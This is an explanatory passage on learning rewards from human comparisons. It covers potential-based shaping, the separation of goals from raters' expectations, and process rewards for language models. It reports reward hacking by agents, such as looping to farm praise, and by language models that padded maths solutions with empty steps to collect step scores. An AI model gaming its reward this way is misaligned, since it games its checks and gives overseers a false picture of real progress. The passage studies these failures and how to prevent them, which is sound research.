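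Designers can also avoid the trap by rewarding changes in progress, as potential-based shaping does. This matters because robot learning now often relies on estimates of progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that a signal for completing the task gives a robot little information about what happened along the way. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people to train a model that estimates progress. They warn that carelessly adding such estimates to the reward can create a "semantic trap", in which a robot learns to collect rewards for intermediate steps instead of completing the task.

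Tan and colleagues used a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. After adapting their model to a new task with a single demonstration, they raised a robot's success rate from almost zero to 95 per cent in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. Their method also guards against the kind of false reward that misled agents in the two-room grid. The model estimates progress from both the starting point and the goal. When the two estimates disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar situations, the program gives the new estimate less weight.

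*Event2Reward* (2026) describes a similar method. The environment reports whether the task is complete and a separate model estimates progress, so the designers can reward the two differently. The method works only if the progress estimate falls when the robot loses progress. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons produces only one number for each step, which may already combine the reward for reaching the goal with credit for getting closer to it.

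## Can the intended goal be inferred from judgements that credit progress?

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to separate the reward for reaching the goal from credit for getting closer to it. The first, $r$, gives a reward for each action in each state. The second, $V$, gives the future return the rater expects from each state. The engineer adjusts both until they predict the raters' choices, then discards $V$ and trains the agent on $r$ alone.

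### Fitting rewards and expectations separately

The method keeps the logistic formula but scores each clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the last state to the rewards inside the clip. A neural network can learn the rewards and values together as two outputs. It can distinguish them because a state's reward counts whenever the agent passes through it, while its value counts only when the clip ends there. If a rater favours clips that end on square 3 of the corridor but gives no extra credit to clips that pass through it and end elsewhere, the network learns a high value and no reward for square 3.

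This works only if some clips continue after the agent reaches the goal. In the original corridor the run ends on square 4, so square 4 can only be the last state of a clip. The engineer then can't tell from the choices whether that square's 10 points belong to $r$ or to $V$, and might discard the goal along with the expectations. Adding a step after the goal, such as a blank screen that marks the end of the run, would solve this.

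### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation is possible under two axioms. They distinguish two kinds of preference. A rater's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones, express the goal. Nobody can watch an endless future, so the engineer has to learn from the rater's preferences between clips. The notation $\ell \succeq \ell'$ means that the rater likes future $\ell$ at least as much as future $\ell'$, and $h \succeq_\partial h'$ means the same for clips $h$ and $h'$.

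The first axiom is that some reward function $r$ expresses the preferences between futures:

$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\big[v_\ell(\gamma) - v_{\ell'}(\gamma)\big] \ge 0$$

Here $v_\ell(\gamma)$ is the expected discounted return of $\ell$. The rater prefers whichever future brings more reward when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

The second axiom connects clips to futures. The rater imagines that the agent will follow some policy $\pi$ in an environment that works in some way $P$, and may be wrong about both. Write $F_{\pi,P}(h)$ for the future that begins with clip $h$ and continues as the rater imagines. Then

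$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff F_{\pi,P}(h) \succeq F_{\pi,P}(h')$$

The rater must also believe that a clip's effects eventually wear off, so that the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on which clip it started with. A rater who thinks the robot in one clip has permanently broken itself doesn't meet this condition.

Given these axioms, the Alignment Theorem has two parts:

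1. Some pair $(r, V)$ gives every clip a bootstrapped return that matches the rater's preferences between clips.
2. In any pair that does so, $r$ also expresses the rater's preferences between futures.

The second part means that the engineer can recover the goal without knowing what the rater believes.

### Why beliefs change the reward only by a constant

The total reward of an endless future can be infinite, so the proof measures each reward relative to the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. The rater's beliefs affect that average, but it is the same for every state.

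In one version of the corridor, square 4 gives 10 points and sends the agent back to square 1. A rater who expects the agent to keep stepping right expects a round to take four steps, for an average of 2.5 points per step. A rater who expects the agent to choose each step by coin toss expects a round to take 13 steps, for an average of 0.77. The table shows the value each rater would assign to each square, relative to square 1.

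| Square | True reward | Relative reward, always right | Value, always right | Relative reward, coin tosses | Value, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.50 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.50 | 2.50 | −0.77 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.50 | 5.00 | −0.77 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 9.23 | 9.23 |

The raters disagree about the values by a different amount on each square, but their relative rewards differ by 1.73 everywhere, and both put square 4 10 points above the others. An agent trained on either set of rewards would keep going round the corridor as fast as it can. The constant difference is harmless here because the task never ends. In a task that does end, a constant added to the rewards could make the agent avoid finishing, as happened with the delivery van, unless the engineer also learns a reward for the time after the end.

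Marklund and Van Roy prove the second part of the theorem by showing that any two reward functions that match the rater's preferences differ only by a scale factor and a constant. But the proof assumes the rater has preferences between all sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones. For example, it uses a sequence that repeats the same action in the same state many times, even if that action would actually move the agent to another state. Nobody would show a rater such a clip, so the theorem doesn't settle how much we can learn from clips of real behaviour.

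### Two raters on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with possible clips in a simulation. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid, and two simulated raters both want it to go to the top right corner and stay there. The true reward is 1 in that corner and 0 everywhere else. Both raters also believe that the robot moves closer to the corner on 90 per cent of its steps and otherwise stays put. But the second rater wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid through a wall and re-enter on the opposite side. This rater therefore expects a robot in any of the other corners to earn a lot of reward, because the goal would be only a step or two away.

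Each rater compared pairs of random clips of length 3 and chose between them by bootstrapped return, with the usual logistic noise. The researchers removed pairs whose clips ended on the same square to make the task harder. They rescaled the learned rewards to between 0 and 1 and compared them with the true rewards. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the typical error had fallen to 0.1, and the method recovered the same goal from both raters.

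The method used 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for a grid with only 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. That is about 300 comparisons for each unknown number. By contrast, people in the van experiment made 1,812 choices altogether. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that speed 15,000 comparisons would take between 12 and 21 hours.

Learning was slower still when expectations had more weight. Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 and 8, and each increase slowed the recovery of the rewards considerably. This is probably because large differences in value make the choices almost certain. If the rater nearly always picks the clip with the better ending, the choices carry little information about the rewards along the way.

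The raters were all simulated, and they followed exactly the formula that the method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* studies human raters but leaves bootstrapped return to future work.

### Clips that end in the same state

An engineer can remove the rater's expectations from a comparison by choosing two clips that end in the same state. Suppose that in the endless corridor, clip A goes from square 4 to 1 to 2, and clip B goes from 2 to 1 to 2. Their scores differ by

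$$[r(4) + r(1) + V(2)] - [r(2) + r(1) + V(2)] = r(4) - r(2) = 10$$

$V(2)$ cancels, so the difference is 10 points for both raters in the table. If we compare clip A with a clip that goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the values no longer cancel. Clip A scores 7.5 points higher for the rater who expects steps to the right and 6.9 points higher for the one who expects coin tosses.

In the simulation, using only pairs of clips with the same end state made learning faster, and the benefit grew with the size of the rater's expectations. Such pairs would also keep the standard method from treating the rater's forecast as reward, because the forecast would be the same for both clips.

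These pairs are easy to find on a grid with 25 squares. They would be much rarer in a video game or a robot's camera images, where two moments seldom match exactly. They also provide no information if both clips have the same reward. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning would have no reason to choose between two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

### Raters who judge in some other way

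The engineer may be wrong about how the rater judges. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether each fitting method would still recover the goal, given unlimited choices. For raters who judge by regret, Marklund and Van Roy assume that the agent itself knows how the environment works.

| How the rater judges | Fit assumes partial return | Fit assumes regret | Fit assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
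| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with true or false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The last column does best because partial return is bootstrapped return with every value set to zero. Fitting both functions therefore works just as well if the rater turns out to have no expectations, though it needs more data.

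Assuming that raters judge by regret can produce the wrong behavior even in a tiny task. Suppose an agent in a good state loses a very small amount of reward by staying there and none by moving to a bad state, where it loses a point on every step. A rater who counts only the reward inside one-step clips will slightly prefer the move. An engineer who assumes that the rater judges by regret will take this preference as evidence that moving is the better decision, and the resulting agent will go to the bad state.

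The third row is the most worrying. A rater who believes the grid wraps around and judges each action by how good a decision it is would approve of walking into the left wall, because they think it leads to the treasure on the right. All three fits would then produce an agent that keeps walking into the wall. With bootstrapped return, the same false belief would only have raised the value of the squares at the left edge, which the engineer would have discarded.

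People's judgements of the delivery van fell about midway between regret and bootstrapped return, so neither of the last two rows describes them well. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a more general model with a third function, $U$, for the state in which a clip starts. This would probably fit people better, but it would make the separation less complete. Suppose each action has one possible result, and we add $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step, subtract $\Phi$ from $V$ and add $\Phi$ to $U$. Every clip keeps exactly the same score, because

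$$[\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)] - \Phi(s_T) + \Phi(s_0) = 0$$

We therefore can't tell from the choices whether $r$ includes this kind of credit for progress. But the credit has the same form as potential-based shaping without discounting, so an agent gains no net credit by returning to a state it has already visited.

### Praise for right steps, and changing expectations

The experiments with the dog and the house suggest that many people judge whether a step is right, not only what they expect after it. Fitting two functions, $r$ and $V$, doesn't remove the credit they give for right steps. In the earlier pair of clips, one robot walks from eight steps away to six, and the other steps back from three and returns. A rater who counts right steps prefers the first clip because it has two and the second has one, even though the second ends closer to the goal. With enough such pairs, the fit has to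 put the credit for right steps into $r$, since no value for being close to the goal can explain the choice. The credit therefore stays in $r$ when $V$ is thrown away.

The simulated raters had fixed beliefs, but a human rater may also come to expect more from a robot after watching it improve during training. If the rater's goal stays the same, the theorem implies that new beliefs should change the rewards only by a constant. A possible remedy, which Marklund and Van Roy didn't test, is therefore to fit a separate $V$ for each stage of training and a single $r$ for all of them.

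There is some evidence that people's beliefs about an agent's skill affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips showed legal driving, but the car went faster in one and left more room for error in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the researchers analysed 46 people in each group.

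People who had seen the crash favoured the safer clips more than those who had seen good driving. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash also described the car's skills less favourably, which supports the idea that they expected it to make mistakes. But the video may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

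Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect of raters' wrong expectations on a grid with cliffs. An agent that never slipped earned 7.9 points when the simulated raters knew this, but only 1.7 when they thought it would move at random 30 per cent of the time. This agent learned its policy directly from the raters' choices, so their mistaken forecasts affected its behaviour. If the engineer could separate the raters' goals from their beliefs, the agent would learn only how bad it is to fall, and could work out how close to the edge it can safely walk.

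### How accurate the rewards have to be

Marklund and colleagues warn in their later paper that perfect separation "may be too difficult", and even a small error does severe harm in their three-state task. When the goal was worth 20 points and each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, a learned reward of 0.2 instead of −1 for the instrumental state was enough to trap the agent. That error is about 6 per cent of the range of the true rewards. The typical error in the simulation was larger, at 10 per cent, even after 15,000 comparisons.

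An error of 10 per cent matters much less on the simulated grid, where the robot can reach the goal and stay there. Where the error falls also matters, because the three-state agent gets stuck only if the instrumental state's reward is too high compared with the others. If the rater fits the model, more data will reduce the error, although halving it usually takes about four times as many comparisons. More data won't correct errors that arise because the rater doesn't judge the way the model assumes.

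### What unlimited comparisons can't reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited choices made according to it always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable but the partial return model isn't, partly because of the unknown constant and partly because clips of one step don't show how much the rater discounts later rewards. The second problem affects chatbots, because the usual method treats a whole answer as one step.

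The third reason is that a rater who never makes mistakes can reveal too little. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble that is equally likely to win some points or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11 points but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent rater prefers a clip of a win to a clip of the safe option, and the safe option to a loss, so these choices can't show whether the agent should gamble.

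Mistakes help because people make fewer of them when the difference in value between two options is large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would choose the safe option over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Nobody would collect enough answers to this one question to tell these two values apart, but comparisons with outcomes of intermediate value would make this easier.

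Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what noisy comparisons by partial return can determine. If raters compare every possible clip, including empty clips and clips of different lengths, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. Comparing one step with an empty clip shows whether the step's reward is positive, so the choices also determine any constant added to every reward. If raters compare only whole runs from the start, their choices do not rule out potential-based shaping, which does no harm. Both results require unlimited data and depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

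The noise in real judgements may not have that form, because some answers are harder to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that learn both a reward and a noise level for each answer. Comparisons alone no longer determine either, because doubling all the rewards and all the noise levels leaves every prediction unchanged. The paper proposes also asking whether a single answer meets each of two fixed standards.

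A learned reward function can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot presses a button that delivers a red or a blue ball with equal chance. Each press is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for red and 0 for blue or the reverse. A rater who judges decisions by their expected results, as regret assumes, would make the same choices in both cases. If the button is then changed to deliver only red balls, each press earns 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that data that depend only on the expected return of each action can leave the learned rewards essentially unconstrained wherever the environment has changed.

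### False beliefs about what happened

The Alignment Theorem holds even if raters are wrong about what will happen after a clip, but it assumes they can see what happens in it. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters thought the video showed it doing so when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. A mistake like this affects the part of the score that the engineer keeps.

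*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the rater believes they saw. If we know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from their approval that they like grasping. In this theory, a rater places some value on each of certain features of behaviour, and judges the behaviour by adding up those values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature seems to be present. The engineer can work out the values from the feedback if the rater's beliefs vary enough. But if a rater always believes that a ball which looks grasped is also undamaged, the engineer can learn only how much they like the two together.

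The engineer would also need an accurate account of those beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how errors in such an account affect the rewards estimated from comparisons.

### Choices don't explain themselves

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more basic limit on methods that infer goals from behaviour. Behaviour results from a goal together with a way of pursuing it, and we observe only the behaviour. Someone who always steps right in the corridor may want to reach square 4 and plan well, want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible, or not plan at all and simply enjoy each step to the right. A reward model that rewards steps to the right mistakenly learns this last goal.

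Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a realistic account has to describe human biases and so is complicated, while some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. The engineer therefore has to assume something about how people pursue their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that under the standard assumptions, a slight mistake about how the environment works, or about how much a person discounts the future, can lead to the wrong reward function.

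Comparing clips has an advantage over watching what people do, because the clips show outcomes as well as actions. Marklund and Van Roy expect this to make it possible to separate goals from beliefs with weaker assumptions. But their method must still assume that raters choose the clips they prefer. A rater who always picked the clip they liked less would make the same choices as someone with the opposite goal and the opposite expectations, so the method would infer the opposite goal.

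## Can raters or learning methods be changed to limit the harm?

Every method that fits rewards to choices has to assume something about how people choose. Engineers can try to make that assumption true by changing how raters judge, or use a learning method that does less harm when it is false.

### Teaching people to judge as the formula assumes

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of changing raters' answers, mostly in the delivery van game. All participants first learned the game's true rewards, so the researchers could check each choice against partial return and regret.

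The first method was to display the relevant numbers next to each clip. One group of 39 people saw the van's score so far. Another group of 43 saw the best score available from the start, the best score still possible after the clip's moves, and the difference between the two. Nobody told them to use these numbers. A control group of 42 saw only the clips.

The second method was training. Each group of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on the last 12. The partial return group also learned what to ignore, such as whether a van looked likely to score more later.

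The third method changed only the question. Each group had nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model favours, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

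| Method | Target: partial return | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people, then test them in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people, then test them in a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Change the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

All the increases were statistically significant. In the new game, people judged a spaceship with different rewards, and only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people, since this group found it harder to concentrate. The control group's choices also matched regret 73 per cent of the time without training, which left less room for improvement.

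People didn't necessarily agree with what they had learned. After training in the first game, those taught regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those taught partial return rated theirs at 4.2.

The researchers then fitted reward functions to the choices and counted how often the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Most of the interventions helped, including two that had not brought people's choices closer to regret. But training people in partial return and testing them in the same game gave worse reward functions than no training. The random pairs lacked some of the early endings needed to determine the unknown constant, and results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included them. The evidence is thin, because the training and question groups were small and the researchers judged the reward functions by comparing curves.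 They also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment, mainly for misunderstanding the game.

Asking raters a new question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, but the only reliable change was that people gave more weight to its decisions.

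Asking people about immediate outcomes didn't stop them from giving credit for progress either, because the van's prospects still influenced their choices. If raters did ignore prospects completely, they would have to call many pairs ties, because when rewards are rare, most of the information raters can give is their forecast of later rewards.

### Treating praise as advice

Engineers can also change how the program uses feedback without changing the raters. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, the method that the TurtleBot's trainer compared with COACH. TAMER chooses the action for which it predicts the best feedback and doesn't add up future feedback, on the assumption that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for every step forward and 0 for every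 step back. At each square, TAMER compares 1 with 0 and steps forward. It doesn't count the praise it could earn later by repeating a step, so it doesn't step back to earn that praise again.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested what happens when a learner gives more weight to future rewards. They first examined feedback from 46 trainers in two earlier experiments and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment in total, including trainers whose agents played Tetris very badly.

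Nineteen of the trainers had taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a steep hill. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each trainer's feedback and trained new agents to maximise the predicted reward. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, and with 0.99, 18 did. These agents collected more predicted reward than agents that drove well.

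These trainers had taught short-sighted agents, and might have reacted differently to one that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore asked 42 people to teach a robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and varied the robot's discount factor. Training again succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle.

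The problem largely disappeared when reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the run. Among 107 people who taught this version, the robot's success hardly depended on its discount factor, as long as the factor was below 1. The corridor with a 10-point prize and 1 point for each step forward shows why. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth 12.8 if the run ends there, less than the 50.3 from shuttling back and forth. If the agent returns to the start after each prize and can earn everything again, going straight is worth about 430.

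This works because the trainer rewards steps forward, and the agent can take many of them most quickly by repeatedly completing the route. It doesn't help if the trainer rewards being near the goal. In the endless corridor described earlier, the agent received the most reward by standing on square 3.

The program also needs to plan well. Knox and Stone tested one that planned mostly around its current position, as programs often must in larger tasks. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for a program that considered the whole maze. Knox and Stone suspected the program favored places it had already visited because it had received praise there, while unexplored places still had a value of zero. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical use.

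### Learning a policy directly from comparisons

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do something similar with pairs of clips. They assume that raters judge by regret, so a clip's score is the sum of its actions' advantages. They also assume that the best policy keeps some randomness, choosing better actions more often but not always. For such a policy $\pi^*$, the advantage of an action depends only on how likely the policy is to choose it:

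$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how random the policy is. An engineer can score a clip without knowing any rewards by adding up the log probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions. Fitting adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices. Because there is no reward model, the agent can't collect learned reward by going in circles.

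In the earlier example, one clip shows a robot walking from eight steps away to six, and the other shows a robot that starts three steps away, steps back and returns. Suppose the current policy steps towards the goal 90 per cent of the time, $\alpha$ is 1 and we ignore discounting. The first clip scores $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.9 = -0.21$ and the second scores $\ln 0.1 + \ln 0.9 = -2.41$, so the formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the rater prefers the first.

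Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret. The unknown constant that caused problems in other methods isn't a problem here, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one.

But a rater who judges by prospects would choose the second clip, because that robot ends up closer to the goal. Fitting the policy to that choice would make it more likely to step back when it is three steps from the goal. Other comparisons might correct this, but the assumption that raters judge by regret is still a weakness, because people judged the delivery van only partly that way.

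Most of Hejna and colleagues' tests couldn't show how their method handles human choices that don't match regret, because a program that estimated regret produced the labels. In those tests, on six simulated robot arm tasks, the method generally matched or beat one that learned a reward function first, and it trained 1.6 times as fast when the input was images. They also tested it on real human choices, using 100 or 500 for each of four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. It was clearly the best of three methods on one set and clearly the worst on another. They suggest that the person who labelled the recordings may have followed fixed rules that didn't match regret.

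### What advice leaves out

An agent that learns only which actions people approve of may not learn what the actions are for. Knox and Stone tested this with robots that had learned to reach the water in the never-ending version of the maze. They blocked the usual route and gave each robot 100 steps to find another. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water, but none of those with a discount factor below 0.9 did. When the route was open but the robots started from ten different squares off it, 18 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water every time.

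Advice also contains the rater's mistakes. If a rater approves of a robot walking into a wall because they wrongly believe this leads to the treasure, TAMER, COACH and contrastive preference learning would all teach the robot to walk into the wall. None of these methods estimates the rater's expectations separately, so the engineer can't discard those expectations.

An engineer therefore has to decide how much to trust the rater's route to the goal. Following the rater's advice makes sense if the route is good and the environment will stay the same. An agent that has to find a better route, or get around a blocked one, needs to know the goal itself, and any credit for progress in its reward function can mislead it.

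### Asking how much is done

Raters could also report progress separately, so that engineers don't mistake it for the goal. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people to say, from 0 to 100, how much of a task a robot had completed. In one experiment, 18 people reported progress while watching recordings of a robot making tea, and another 18 rated its performance on the same scale. The table shows the average final answers.

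| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished the task | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it and finished | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and never recovered | 23.4 | 91.0 |

People rated the last recording highly because the robot's latest movements looked good, even though the task had failed. The progress reports showed the failure.

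In a separate experiment with 40 people, reporting progress was no slower or more tiring than rating. Yu and colleagues also asked 40 passers-by to steer a robot arm that added a topping to ice cream, then assess their own attempts. In all six failed attempts, the final reported progress was below 90. When one person moved the arm back to the start to try again, their reported progress also fell.

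People who report a robot's progress still give it credit for partial completion, but the engineer now knows what their number means. Yu and colleagues intend the number to depend only on the current state of the task, not on how the robot got there. This makes it suitable as the potential in potential-based shaping, but not as a reward at every step, because the robot could stop at 90 per cent and keep collecting 90 points.

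Yu and colleagues suggest that progress reports could also expose a cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up. They didn't train an agent on the reports, so we don't know how well either use would work.

### Asking what the steps are for

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking people about their goals before showing them any behaviour. Someone who wants a self-driving taxi might first say it should avoid traffic and roadworks and, when asked why, explain that they want to save time. They may also want to avoid tolls to save money. The questions continue until the person names things they want for their own sake. The designer then looks for ways to measure these, such as the trip's length in minutes and its cost in dollars.

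The designer still has to find out how much each measure matters. Shi and Knox do this by asking people to compare imaginary results, such as a trip of 25 minutes for $9 and one of 30 minutes for $4. Someone who chooses the faster trip values saving five minutes at more than $5. They choose the next question to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. Because raters compare completed trips, they have nothing to forecast and no intermediate steps to reward.

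Shi and Knox haven't tested the framework on people or robots. It treats every answer as certain, so a single mistaken answer could permanently rule out the correct weights. It also lets designers replace a measure with its causes if those are easier to measure, which can put intermediate steps back into the reward function. The replacement is safe only if designers know all the causes. If they replaced travel time with traffic and roadworks but forgot distance, the taxi might take a long detour on empty roads.

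This approach suits tasks like driving, where people can list the results they care about. Progress reports may be easier for tasks like scrambling an egg, where people can see how far the robot has got but would struggle to describe the result with a few measurements.

### Correcting the agent while it learns

If people are still giving feedback when an agent starts going round in circles, they can give that behaviour negative feedback. Knox and Stone's trainers did this. Most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, unlike trainers in earlier experiments. The table shows how many avoided positive reward cycles in the version of the maze where reaching the water ended the run.

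| Robot's discount factor | Trainers | Trainers whose feedback contained no positive reward cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |

The groups are small, but trainers seem to have adapted somewhat to robots that exploited their praise. Their adjustments usually weren't enough, since 10 of the 14 trainers in the last two rows still left at least one loop that gave a net reward. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward overall also created such a loop, because a few squares can bring a net reward even when the session's total is negative.

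Ho and colleagues found the same difficulty when people kept rewarding the steps their dog was exploiting. Continued feedback therefore lets people correct an agent, but they may keep rewarding the same behaviour instead.

Raters who compare short clips may never see the loop. The bicycle that rode in circles had a turning radius of at least 20 metres, so at 5 metres per second a lap would take at least 25 seconds. A two-second clip would show it riding either towards the goal or away from it, and a rater would reasonably prefer a clip of it riding towards the goal. Raters would probably prefer even a clip of a whole lap to one in which the bicycle fell over. Progress reports over a longer recording would make the loop easier to notice, because the reported progress would rise and then fall back to its starting value on every lap.

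## Does credit for steps distort the training of language models?

A program steering a bicycle can go in circles because it takes many actions before its run ends, whereas a chatbot in ordinary training takes only one action per run, which is to write a complete answer.

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and nothing follows them, partial return, bootstrapped return and regret all predict the same choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* adds that engineers can derive the usual method of training chatbots from either partial return or regret. A forecast of what comes next matters only if the rater looks past the answer, for example by favouring one that ends with a useful question because the conversation will probably go well from there.

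Language models increasingly work as agents, which may take dozens of steps to edit a film or repair a program. The preference models give different results here, as they did for the delivery van. But engineers seldom ask people to compare unfinished agent runs. Most of the credit for steps in current training comes from programs or other language models, so its effects show what such credit does to a learner but not how human raters would give it.

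### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Suppose a model works through a maths problem in six steps and makes a mistake in the fifth. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes all six steps less likely, including the four good ones. A *process reward* scores each step, so it can encourage the first four and discourage the fifth. The reward model that produces these scores is called a process reward model.

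In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer, using school maths problems. Both led to about the same share of wrong answers, but final-answer feedback needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Among solutions with a correct answer, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14 per cent in earlier work.

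For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. Labellers judged progress as well as correctness, marking a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was reasonable but did not, and negative otherwise. The researchers then counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, so the scores did not distinguish steps that made progress from reasonable steps that did not. When they used the reward model to choose the best of many finished solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 78 per cent of problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained on outcomes.

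Using step scores only to pick among finished solutions has a mild effect, because the model that writes the solutions never learns from the scores. Training that model on the scores reinforces whatever scores well.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on maths problems with a reward for the right answer plus a score for every step. Another model, rather than a person, labelled the steps. It wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. Each label was therefore a forecast of success, much like the value of a square in the corridor, and training added these forecasts up as reward.

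The models learned to write more steps. In one example, a model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 without solving anything. It then wrote steps of a single word or emoji, some of which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The total reward came to 146.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps that score below the threshold lose points and the rest earn nothing. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last gets nothing, because the reward for the answer already covers that step. The table applies both to a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, with a threshold of 0.8 for Clip.

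| Rule | Three steps | Ten more steps scoring 0.9 | Ten more steps scoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores | 2.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Clip | −0.1 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under Delta, all the step scores cancel except the first, much as the scores in the middle of a run cancel in potential-based shaping. Padding adds no reward under Delta or Clip, and Clip also penalises poor padding. A fixed penalty for each step is less reliable, because it could still favour padding in Gao and colleagues' tests on artificially padded solutions.

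On a standard set of competition problems, the smallest model got 24.9 per cent right before training and 30.6 per cent after training on correct answers alone. When the raw step scores were added, its score dropped to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data and later fell further. With both remedies, Clip and Delta, it reached 31.4 per cent, less than one percentage point above training on correct answers alone.

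### The sum or the worst step

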